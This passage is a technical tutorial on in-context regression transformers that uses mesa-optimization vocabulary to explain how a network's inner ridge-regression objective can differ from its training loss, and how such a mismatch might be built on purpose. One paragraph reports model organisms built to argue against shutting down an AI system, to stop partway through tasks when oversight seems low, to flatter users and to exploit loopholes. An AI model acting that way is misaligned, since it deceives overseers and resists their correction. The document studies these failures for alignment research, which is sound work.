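# Building a Mismatch Between Inner and Outer Objectives in In-Context Regression Transformers

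## In-context regression and its two objectives

In-context regression means predicting a number from examples in a neural network's input, or prompt. The prompt lists several inputs from one small regression problem, each with its label, and ends with a new input whose label the network has to predict. The network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, so any information about the current problem exists only in the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its answer.

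The same ability first drew attention in large language models such as GPT-3, which can translate a French word after seeing a few others paired with their English translations. It is hard to study in these models because it is unclear whether the model learned a new task from the prompt or only picked out a task from its training text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on simple functions such as linear ones, where the experimenter knows both the task and the right answer.

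Training such a network minimizes one objective, a loss over the network's weights. The trained network's predictions may themselves minimize a second objective, which depends only on the examples in the prompt. If the two objectives were mismatched, the network would be a very small example of a problem that AI safety researchers worry about in large systems.

### The prompt and the training loss

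A task is one regression problem, fixed by a hidden weight vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. (This $w$ belongs to the problem. The network's own weights are a separate and much larger set, written $\theta$.) Each label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus some noise:

$$y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

A prompt with $n$ examples is the sequence $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_\star)$, where the pairs are the context and $x_\star$ is the query. Garg and colleagues used no noise and $d = 20$ dimensions, and drew every coordinate of $w$ and of the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The noisy version is common in later theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses it as the basic model.

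Training draws a fresh $w$ for every prompt, then fresh inputs, then computes the labels. The network predicts, and gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error. Since a transformer can make a prediction at every position of the prompt in one pass, each pair serves as a query for the pairs before it. With $C_i$ for the first $i$ pairs and $f_\theta$ for the network, the outer objective is

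$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(f_\theta(C_i, x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\bigr)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks, inputs and noise. It makes no difference to the ranking of networks whether the target is the noisy label or the clean value $w \cdot x_{i+1}$, because independent noise on the target adds the same constant to every network's loss.

The fresh draw forces the network to use the context. Garg and colleagues trained a network of 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it saw 32 million different weight vectors. They estimated that a model that memorized all of these vectors and used the best one for a new task would still have an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The trained network's error was below 0.001 with 40 in-context examples, so it must be computing something close to an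 estimate of $w$ from the examples.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Statistics has standard recipes for that estimate. Stack the context inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Ordinary least squares picks the vector $v$ with the smallest total squared error on the context:

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2 = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

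The closed form on the right requires $d$ examples with linearly independent inputs. With fewer, many vectors fit the context perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest.

Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared length of the vector:

$$\hat w_\lambda = \arg\min_v \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2\right] = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

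*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) writes least squares and ridge regression as one family, with least squares as the case $\lambda = 0$. A positive $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero, so it fits the context less closely but is more stable when the labels are noisy or the inputs nearly repeat one another. In both cases, the prediction for the query is $x_\star \cdot \hat w$.

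A prompt in two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Let the true vector be $w = (2, -1)$, and let the context contain three examples:

- $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with label 2.2 (noise +0.2)
- $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with label −0.9 (noise +0.1)
- $x_3 = (1, 1)$ with label 0.7 (noise −0.3)

Multiplying out gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 2.9 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

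Least squares inverts the matrix as it is and returns $(2.0, -1.1)$. Ridge adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry before inverting. With $\lambda = 1$, which is large enough to make the effect clear, it returns $(1.1125, -0.4375)$.

| Vector | Squared error on the context | The same plus the penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | Prediction at (1, −1) | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True $w$ | 0.14 | 5.14 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
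| Least squares | 0.12 | 5.33 | 3.10 | 0.90 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.40 | 2.83 | 1.55 | 0.675 |

Least squares fits the context slightly better than the true weights do, because it fits part of the noise. Each method does better than the other by its own measure. The difference between their predictions depends on the query. Ridge predicts half of what least squares predicts at (1, −1) and three quarters at (1, 1), because the three examples carry more information about the (1, 1) direction and the penalty therefore shrinks the prediction less. At the query (0.53, 0.71) both methods predict 0.279, so testing a network only on that query would not show which method it followed.

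### Base objective and mesa-objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for describing two objectives in one system. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because it runs no search.

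Training a neural network is a search over network weights, which makes the training algorithm an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select among networks the base objective. Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and the criterion it uses to select among its own possible outputs is the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer alignment is the problem of closing any gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

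In the regression setting, the base objective is the outer objective, $L(\theta)$. The mesa-objective corresponds to the inner objective, which is the function of the context data whose minimizer the network's predictions follow, for example the ridge formula with a particular $\lambda$. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, applied the term to transformers and gave evidence that trained networks take gradient steps on such a function while processing a prompt. Whether reproducing a minimizer makes a network an optimizer in the strict sense is debatable.

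The outer objective $L$ takes a whole network and averages its loss over all tasks, while the inner ridge objective takes one candidate vector and scores it on one context. Because they take different inputs, they have to be compared through predictions. They agree when the predictions from the vector that minimizes the inner objective also achieve the lowest attainable outer loss, and they differ when other predictions would achieve a lower loss. A network that followed ridge with $\lambda = 1$ on prompts with as little noise as the one above would predict 1.55 where the true value is 3, so it would minimize its inner objective exactly and still do badly on the outer one.

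A mismatch as crude as that would raise the training loss, and further training would tend to remove it. The mismatches that concern Hubinger and colleagues leave the training loss untouched. Their argument rests on how training selects. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the behaviour, or policy, of the network with weights $\theta$, and assume that a mesa-optimizer does the best it can by its own objective. Then

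$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the second expression. The base optimizer scores the model's behaviour, and training never evaluates the objective that produced it, so mesa-objectives whose outputs score equally well on the training data are equally acceptable. As Hanada (2026) writes in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, "the two only have to agree on the training data".

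In one example from the 2019 paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward until the doors are blue and other objects are red. Hubinger and colleagues call a system like the red-seeking agent pseudo-aligned. Another example is harder to fix with better data. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay in the reward indicates that the lamp is what matters, but an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamp light, so selecting agents by their output cannot separate them.

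The regression version is easy to construct on paper. If every training query fell where least squares and ridge give the same prediction, as (0.53, 0.71) does for the worked context, networks following either formula would have identical training loss, and the loss could not determine which of them training produced. Elsewhere, their predictions would differ.

However, many training procedures penalize the size of the network's weights, which does act on the network's internals. Hubinger and colleagues count this as selection on internals, but call it very coarse. The penalty may favour some networks over others with the same loss, but it does not depend on what those networks optimize.

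### Why build one on purpose

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study because it is convenient and because some of what they learn applies to other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal from Anthropic, applied the term to AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a particular flaw. At the time, there was almost no strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model that performs well in training so that it can pursue a different objective once deployed. A model that hides a flaw well will escape detection, so the proposal was to study models whose flaw is already known. Researchers can then vary the training conditions to find out what produces the flaw, and test methods for detecting and repairing it.

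The proposal grades such demonstrations by realism. The least realistic is an existence proof, in which explicit training or prompting produces the behaviour, showing only that it is possible. In the most realistic, the behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The amount of artificial steering a demonstration needed roughly indicates how far models are from failing this way naturally.

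Most current model organisms are language models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five, all built by adding a small set of trained weights to the open model Qwen3-8B. Each has one fault that appears only when the instructions suggest little oversight. For example, one argues against shutting down an AI system, and another stops partway through an enumerated task. Each also has a control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses small datasets to induce four kinds of failure, including sycophancy and exploiting loopholes in a task's specification. It provides a yes-or-no test for each kind to judge whether a response is misaligned.

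These definitions describe behaviour. They do not identify a function that the model arguing against shutdown is minimizing, and it may not be minimizing anything. A claim about its objective would be an interpretation of its text.

A claim about a regressor's inner objective can be exact, because every candidate objective is a formula with a computable minimizer. An experimenter can compare the network's outputs with the minimizer's on the same thousand prompts. Zhao similarly attributes linear regression's popularity as a test case to the fact that the statistically natural answers are known in advance. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes a line of work that uses in-context regression transformers as a controlled testbed in this way.

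They also illustrate a limit of the method with a two-dimensional example. It has a single observation, the input (1, 1) with label 1, and compares two assumptions about which weight vectors are likely before any data is seen. One is a bell curve around zero. The other is a "spike-and-slab" distribution, which concentrates part of its probability at or near zero and spreads the rest widely. After the observation, both give an average weight vector of (0.5, 0.5), and so the same point prediction for any query, although the spread of plausible vectors is quite different. Disagreement between the network and the formula on well-chosen prompts can therefore rule out an inner objective, but agreement doesn't rule out other candidates that give the same predictions.

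That is still a much firmer basis than a language model offers, and a network of this size takes little enough compute that it can be trained many times, changing one setting at a time. It is still unclear whether a builder can make the inner and outer objectives differ on purpose, and whether we could learn anything from the resulting network about misalignment in systems that do more than fit lines. Making the objectives differ is difficult because ordinary training on this problem tends to bring them together.

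## Why ordinary training makes the two objectives agree

For every prompt, one prediction minimizes the expected squared error, and in the standard setup a ridge formula gives that prediction. A network that trains well therefore makes predictions close to the formula's, whatever computation it uses.

### The best prediction for a prompt

Fix a prompt with context $C$ and query $x_\star$, and let $a$ be the network's prediction. Many different tasks could have produced this prompt, so the label $y_\star$ is uncertain even for an ideal predictor. Write $m = \mathbb{E}[y_\star \mid C, x_\star]$ for the average label over those tasks, weighted by their probability. Adding and subtracting $m$ inside the square gives

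$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a - y_\star)^2 \mid C, x_\star\bigr] = (a - m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y_\star \mid C, x_\star).$$

The cross term vanishes because $y_\star - m$ averages to zero. The variance does not depend on $a$, so the best prediction is $a = m$. A sufficiently flexible network can give a different output for every prompt, so it minimizes the average loss by predicting each prompt's $m$. Akyürek and colleagues use the same argument to predict what their trained networks should compute.

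In linear regression the label is $w \cdot x_\star$ plus noise that averages to zero, so $m = x_\star \cdot \mathbb{E}[w \mid C]$. Here $\mathbb{E}[w \mid C]$ is the posterior mean, the average of all possible weight vectors, each weighted by its probability given the context. Predicting $m$ still leaves some error. For inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that this error equals the trace of the posterior covariance, which is the sum of the variances of the $d$ weights given the context.

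Averaging over all training prompts gives

$$L(\theta) = L_{\min} + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f_\theta(C, x_\star) - x_\star \cdot \mathbb{E}[w \mid C]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Any departure from the posterior mean costs its own square, weighted by how often training produces the prompts on which it occurs.

### Why the posterior mean is ridge regression

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weight vector given the context is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed labels under it. Let each coordinate of $w$ come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

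$$p(w \mid C) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Adding the exponents and taking out the factor $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ gives

$$p(w \mid C) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

The square bracket is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, and the vector that minimizes it is the most probable one. Because the bracket is quadratic in $w$, the posterior is itself Gaussian. A Gaussian is symmetric about its peak, so its mean lies at the peak, and

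$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid C] = \Bigl(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Bigr)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) does the calculation for a Gaussian prior with any mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The posterior mean becomes

$$\Bigl(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_0^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\Bigr).$$

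The penalty now pulls the estimate towards $\mu_0$ instead of zero, most strongly in the directions where training tasks vary least. If all training tasks were close to one vector, the trained network would default to that vector whenever the context was short.

The strength $\lambda$ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the task weights, so $\lambda = 1$, which did so badly on the earlier three-example prompt, is correct only if the two variances are equal. The noise in that prompt had a standard deviation closer to 0.2. With $\tau = 1$, this gives $\lambda = 0.04$ and an estimate of about $(1.93, -1.05)$. The prediction at $(1, -1)$ is then 2.98, close to the true value of 3.

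It is possible to say how much a wrong $\lambda$ costs on average. Suppose the context covers all directions equally, so that $X^\top X = sI$, where $s$ is roughly the number of examples if the inputs have variance 1. The expected squared error in each coordinate of the ridge estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\tau^2 + s\sigma^2}{(s + \lambda)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero again gives $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ for every $s$, so the same value is best for short and long contexts. With $\tau^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $s = 3$, the error is 0.013 at the best $\lambda$ and 0.070 at $\lambda = 1$. Smaller departures from the best $\lambda$ raise the error much less. At $s = 20$, plain least squares has an error only 0.2% above that of the best ridge formula, so the training loss on long contexts is nearly the same for both.

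A single best $\lambda$ also requires the same noise level in every prompt. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) trained networks on prompts with different noise levels. Its benchmark is a ridge formula that uses each prompt's true noise variance, which the network would have to estimate from the context.

### Where each part of the inner objective comes from

The derivation assembles the inner objective from parts with separate sources, and a builder can change each source independently.

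| Part | Form in the standard setup | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data term | Squared error on the context | Noise distribution |
| Penalty | $\lambda$ times the squared length of $w$ | Task prior, with $\lambda$ set by its variance relative to the noise |
| Reported summary | Posterior mean | Outer loss |

If the noise had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the exponent would contain absolute errors instead of squared ones. A prior that favours vectors with many zeros would replace the squared length with another penalty. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) accordingly treats linear regression with a Gaussian prior and with a sparse prior as different function classes.

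The outer loss determines what the network learns to output. With squared error, it learns to approximate the posterior mean, and with absolute error, the posterior median. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, applies to networks that output probabilities. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) derives that minimizing it makes the network approximate the whole distribution of possible labels.

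Squared error appears in the outer objective because the builder chose it, and in the inner objective because the logarithm of a Gaussian density contains a squared distance. If the builder switched the outer loss to absolute error and kept everything else Gaussian, the best predictions would not change, because the median of a Gaussian is also its mean. The network would still reach the lowest possible outer loss, even though its inner objective used squared error and the outer one used absolute error. The two objectives are therefore mismatched only if they lead to different predictions.

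The table is exact only in the Gaussian case. Minimizing the data term plus the penalty gives the most probable weight vector, while minimizing the outer squared error requires the posterior mean, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a task has a single weight that is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the context is one example with input 1, label 0.2 and noise variance 1. The most probable weight is +1, but the posterior mean is 0.197, which is not a possible weight. *Bayes' Power* has a similar case, in which a network trained only on step functions makes smooth predictions, as the true posterior does.

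*On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) examines when the posterior mean can be written as a minimizer. For removing Gaussian noise from a signal, the posterior mean under any prior solves some penalized least-squares problem, though the penalty generally differs from the one the prior supplies. The posterior mean for removing Laplacian noise can also take this form. So a penalty fitted to a network's outputs may not reveal the task prior, and a squared data term does not prove that the training noise was Gaussian.

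### How a transformer carries out the minimization

The argument so far is only about which predictions are best. It does not show that a transformer can compute them or that training finds weights that do.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights by hand to show that a single attention layer can take one step of the minimization. An attention layer updates each position of the prompt by adding a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. The weights come from dot products between vectors computed at the two positions. Standard transformers pass these products through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves this function out.

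Take the squared error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (v \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ on the context. One step of gradient descent from $v = 0$ with step size $\eta$ leads to $v_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

$$x_\star \cdot v_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_\star).$$

This is a sum of labels, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query, which is the form that linear attention computes. In the construction, two weight matrices select the input part of each position, a third selects the label with its sign reversed, and a fourth multiplies by $\eta/n$. The final read-out reverses the sign again.

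On the three-example prompt, one step with $\eta = 1$ predicts 0.90 at $(1, 1)$, exactly the least-squares answer. At $(1, -1)$ it predicts 1.03, only a third of the least-squares answer, because the examples cover the $(1, 1)$ direction three times as well. Stopping after one step therefore shrinks the estimate much as a penalty does, even though the step descends an objective with no penalty.

von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer from a random start on noiseless problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. For comparison they took their construction and tuned its step size on 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss, and their predictions almost coincided on new tasks. After one rescaling, the trained weight matrices also matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of both sets of weights had the same loss again. The averaging is the more convincing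 test, since two networks that reach the same outputs by different computations would generally not survive it.

Training set the layer's step size to the value that gives the lowest average loss when only one step is available, so the outer objective tunes the inner algorithm as well as its target. Networks with more layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps, to even out how well the data cover different directions, closely matched these networks. However, the simple averaging test no longer worked in five-layer networks with separate weights in each layer, and the match was looser with softmax attention. The experiments had no label noise, and the researchers left noise and weight penalties to later work, so this study does not test the $\lambda$ formula.

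In work on mesa-optimization, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict the next vector in sequences where each vector is a linear function of the one before, instead of using regression prompts. A single linear layer again learned one gradient step on the squared error over the sequence so far, but this time it learned the starting weights as well as the step size. In six-layer networks, an expression with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of 3,200, reproduced the trained behaviour. The expression is hard to interpret, so they also trained linear probes to predict the next vector from the networks' intermediate values. The probes were more accurate on later layers than on earlier ones, as expected if each layer refines an estimate. They also proved that a linear transformer with enough layers can minimize squared error plus a ridge penalty.

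### When training reaches such a solution

These experiments show what training found in particular runs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved what it should find in the simplest case. For one layer of linear attention, noiseless labels, standard normal task weights and Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a single preconditioned gradient step. Preconditioned means that the step size differs between directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, the best step size in that direction is

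$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

When the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, this becomes $n/(n+d+1)$, or about 0.48 for ten examples in ten dimensions. It approaches 1 as the context grows.

Collecting terms makes the result easy to compare with ridge regression. The estimate after the step is

$$\bigl((n+1)\,\Sigma + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\, I\bigr)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

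where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the input variances. The formula has the shape of ridge regression, but the matrix $X^\top X$ of the actual prompt has been replaced by a multiple of the covariance that training prompts share, and the penalty is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. For 20-dimensional inputs of variance 1, that is a penalty of 20 in a problem without any noise, where the posterior mean has $\lambda = 0$. Ahn and colleagues describe this term as a regularizer that matters most when examples are few. Its source is the architecture. A single layer has to use the same step sizes for every prompt, and shrinking the estimate limits the damage on prompts where they fit badly.

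For deeper networks, their theorems mostly identify critical points, where the loss has zero slope but may not be at its lowest. In experiments, three-layer networks did reach weights of the predicted form. Similar results hold for networks with softmax. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax networks with several attention heads from random starting weights. The heads separated into a positive and a negative group, whose combined output approximates a gradient step. The researchers proved that the resulting error is within a proportional factor of the Bayesian optimum. When the inputs had unequal variances, the networks again learned a preconditioned step.

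A network can minimize the same inner objective with different algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that predictions improve from layer to layer at the rate of iterative Newton's method, which is exponentially faster than gradient descent. The match persisted with label noise of standard deviation 0.1, where the target includes a ridge term. Newton's method and gradient descent approach the same minimizer, so the finding corrects only the description of how the network minimizes the inner objective.

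Next-token training can also converge to a gradient step that predicts badly. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences in which a hidden diagonal matrix rotates each complex coordinate from one position to the next without changing its magnitude. The network is one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps from a convenient diagonal starting point. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent with mean zero and finite moments, training provably converges to a network that performs one gradient step on the least-squares objective.

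With a normally distributed first vector, though, the network's prediction averages only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence. A coordinate's size is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences, and the right step size is one over the square of that size. Training, however, learns a single step size for all coordinate sizes. Large coordinates dominate the squared loss, so the learned step size is suited to them and far too small for typical ones. It equals the average fourth power of a coordinate divided by its average sixth power, which for a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ is $3\sigma^4/15\sigma^6 = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. If the first vector instead has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, one step size is right for every sequence, and the predictions converge to the true value.

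Zheng and colleagues proved that training does not converge to a plain gradient step when the first vector is always all ones. In their simulations, the trained weights resembled those of a preconditioned gradient step. Whether transformers learn gradient descent therefore depends on the data distribution and the architecture, even in problems this small.

### Which formula full-size networks follow

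Akyürek and colleagues tested the $\lambda$ formula in standard transformers. Their problems had eight dimensions and 40 example pairs per prompt, and training ran for 500,000 iterations. They searched over network sizes and got the lowest validation loss with 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four attention heads. They compared this network's predictions with those of textbook methods, including nearest neighbours, one gradient step, ridge regression with several penalties, and least squares.

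Without noise, the network's predictions closely matched those of least squares, with a normalized squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The most informative prompts have fewer than eight examples, so many weight vectors fit them perfectly. On these prompts, the network's predictions agreed with those of the shortest such vector. The derivation implies this result, because the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior centred on zero approaches the shortest exact fit as the noise goes to zero.

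When the researchers added noise and varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, the ridge penalty that best described the trained network was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in every setting. They measured the fit on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where different penalties give clearly different predictions. On long prompts, many values of the penalty $\lambda$ would have fitted almost equally well.

The agreement broke down in small networks. All the depth experiments used noiseless data, for which the best formula is least squares:

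- **One layer:** a single gradient step was the closest match, though not a good one in absolute terms.
- **Two to four layers:** ridge regression described the predictions best.
- **Eight layers or more:** the predictions matched least squares.

Varying the hidden size produced a similar shift. The middle group is the most interesting for building a mismatch, because these networks behaved as if there were a ridge penalty even though neither the noise nor the prior justified one. A possible reason comes from the theorem for a single linear layer, where shrinkage compensates for a computation too short to reach the minimizer. But the experiment compares outputs with a list of known formulas, so it can only show that ridge regression was the closest match on that list.

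Some evidence suggests that large networks compute the estimate explicitly. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the intermediate values and could decode $X^\top y$ around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12, the same order in which the closed-form formula produces them. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from a control network trained with a fixed weight vector, a task that can be solved without learning the weights from the context.

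### What can survive training

Ordinary training is a poor way to produce a mismatch because any departure from the posterior mean on training prompts raises the loss. According to *Bayes' Power*, exact agreement would require unlimited training data, a network able to represent the posterior mean, and a training run that finds the optimum. Even then, agreement is guaranteed only on inputs that the training distribution can produce. A mismatch can survive if one of these conditions fails, or if the builder has prevented training from updating part of the network.

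If the two objectives disagree only on prompts that never occur in training, the disagreement does not affect the average training loss. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found that the agreement between transformers and least squares weakens when manipulated prompts push the prediction outside the training distribution. Tests on unusual inputs and tasks, or at noise levels absent from training, can reveal such disagreements. For example, a network trained with one ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ may keep its old $\lambda$ when the ratio changes.

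Restricting the set of training tasks can also create a mismatch, by changing the prior. If training draws on only $M$ weight vectors, the posterior mean is a weighted average of those $M$ vectors, and a network that computes it agrees perfectly with the outer objective. But the network's objective differs from the intended one if the builder wanted it to handle any linear task. With enough distinct training tasks, networks tend to behave like ridge regression instead, even though ridge regression has a slightly higher training loss.

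Shallow networks keep a penalty that the data do not justify because they cannot compute anything better. A network that is large enough can also keep one if training stops short of the optimum. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models training as a trade-off between a predictor's loss and its complexity, with a prior probability that falls steeply as complexity rises. In this model, a simple predictor with a slightly higher loss can prevail until enough training outweighs its prior advantage. The 0.2% difference between least squares and the best ridge formula at 20 examples illustrates how weak the pressure to change predictors can be.

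The builder can adjust network depth and training length here, and both change the effect of adjusting the penalty or the number of tasks. They give less control than the other settings, because the builder chooses a limit and then has to find out which formula the network learns.

A builder can design a layer to solve a ridge problem with a fixed $\lambda$ that training cannot change. However, training the surrounding weights may still undo the effect of this choice. If an earlier layer multiplies every input by $c$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ on the rescaled inputs gives the same predictions as penalty $\lambda/c^2$ on the original ones. Freezing $\lambda$ while leaving the input scale trainable therefore does not fix the inner objective. When the penalty is too strong, training can make the two objectives agree again by increasing $c$.

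Another way to choose the formula is to change the training target. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trains a small transformer to output the least-squares estimate at the query instead of the label. The noise variance is 0.04 and the task weights have variance 1, so training on labels would push the network towards $\lambda = 0.04$. The least-squares target has $\lambda = 0$. Since the context and query fully determine this target, the network reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing it. Its inner objective then agrees with its training loss, and any mismatch is with the original goal of predicting labels.

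## Choosing the mismatch and measuring it

A builder can compare a network's inner objective with the training loss or with the goal of predicting labels. For a network trained to output the least-squares estimate, that choice determines whether there is a mismatch. The builder should make the choice before training, and also write down which formulas the network might follow and how to tell them apart.

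### The training loss and the intended objective

The least-squares target is one case of a training target $t(C, x_\star)$ computed from the prompt. If $t is instead the ridge prediction with $\lambda = 1$, a fully trained network's inner objective is ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$, however little noise the labels contain. Its squared error on labels exceeds the minimum by $\mathbb{E}[(t - m)^2]$, where $m$ is again the average label given the prompt. In the earlier calculation with three examples, this choice of $\lambda$ raised the error per coordinate from 0.013 to 0.070. The network has still learned its training objective perfectly, so this extra error is a failure only if the goal is to predict labels accurately.

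Adding a penalty to the usual loss has a similar effect. For example, the loss $(a - y_\star)^2 + \alpha a^2$ penalizes large predictions. Its expected value is lowest at $a = m/(1+\alpha)$, so the trained network shrinks every prediction by the same factor, and its predictions are again the best possible for its training loss. Changing the training loss usually changes the inner objective to match. The remaining gap is between the training loss and the builder's intention, which Hubinger and colleagues would class as a failure of outer alignment.

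Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, trained small networks on the least-squares target. Each prompt contained 50 noisy examples from a line with an intercept and a slope. Over ten runs, the average squared difference between output and target ranged from 0.000058 to 0.0032. For the most accurate run, Hagiwara regressed the outputs on ten candidate terms. The three terms of the least-squares formula had coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and the other coefficients were below 0.02 in absolute value. The fit explained 99.997% of the variance.

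This mismatch with label prediction is tiny, though. With 50 examples, the best formula for predicting labels, ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.04$, gives predictions that differ from those of least squares by about 0.0000014 in mean square, roughly a fortieth of the network's own error. Comparing average errors on such prompts could hardly show which formula the network follows. Making the gap visible requires a heavier penalty in the target or much shorter contexts.

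| Setup | Inner objective and training loss | Inner objective and intention |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as targets, large network, long training | Agree | Agree on tasks like the training tasks |
| Targets computed from a heavily penalized formula | Agree | Differ |
| Few training tasks, although the builder wants any task | Agree | Differ on new tasks |
| Network too shallow, or with a fixed penalty that training cannot undo | Differ | Differ |

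Only the last row has an inner objective that differs from the training loss on the training prompts themselves. The two rows above it can still test methods for inferring a network's objective, since the tester's task is the same whichever goal the objective differs from.

### Reference estimators and distinguishing inputs

The builder needs at least two reference estimators, one for the intended objective and one for the objective the network is likely to have. A small distance to one estimator is weak evidence that the network has the corresponding objective if another estimator is just as close, as in the 50-example prompts.

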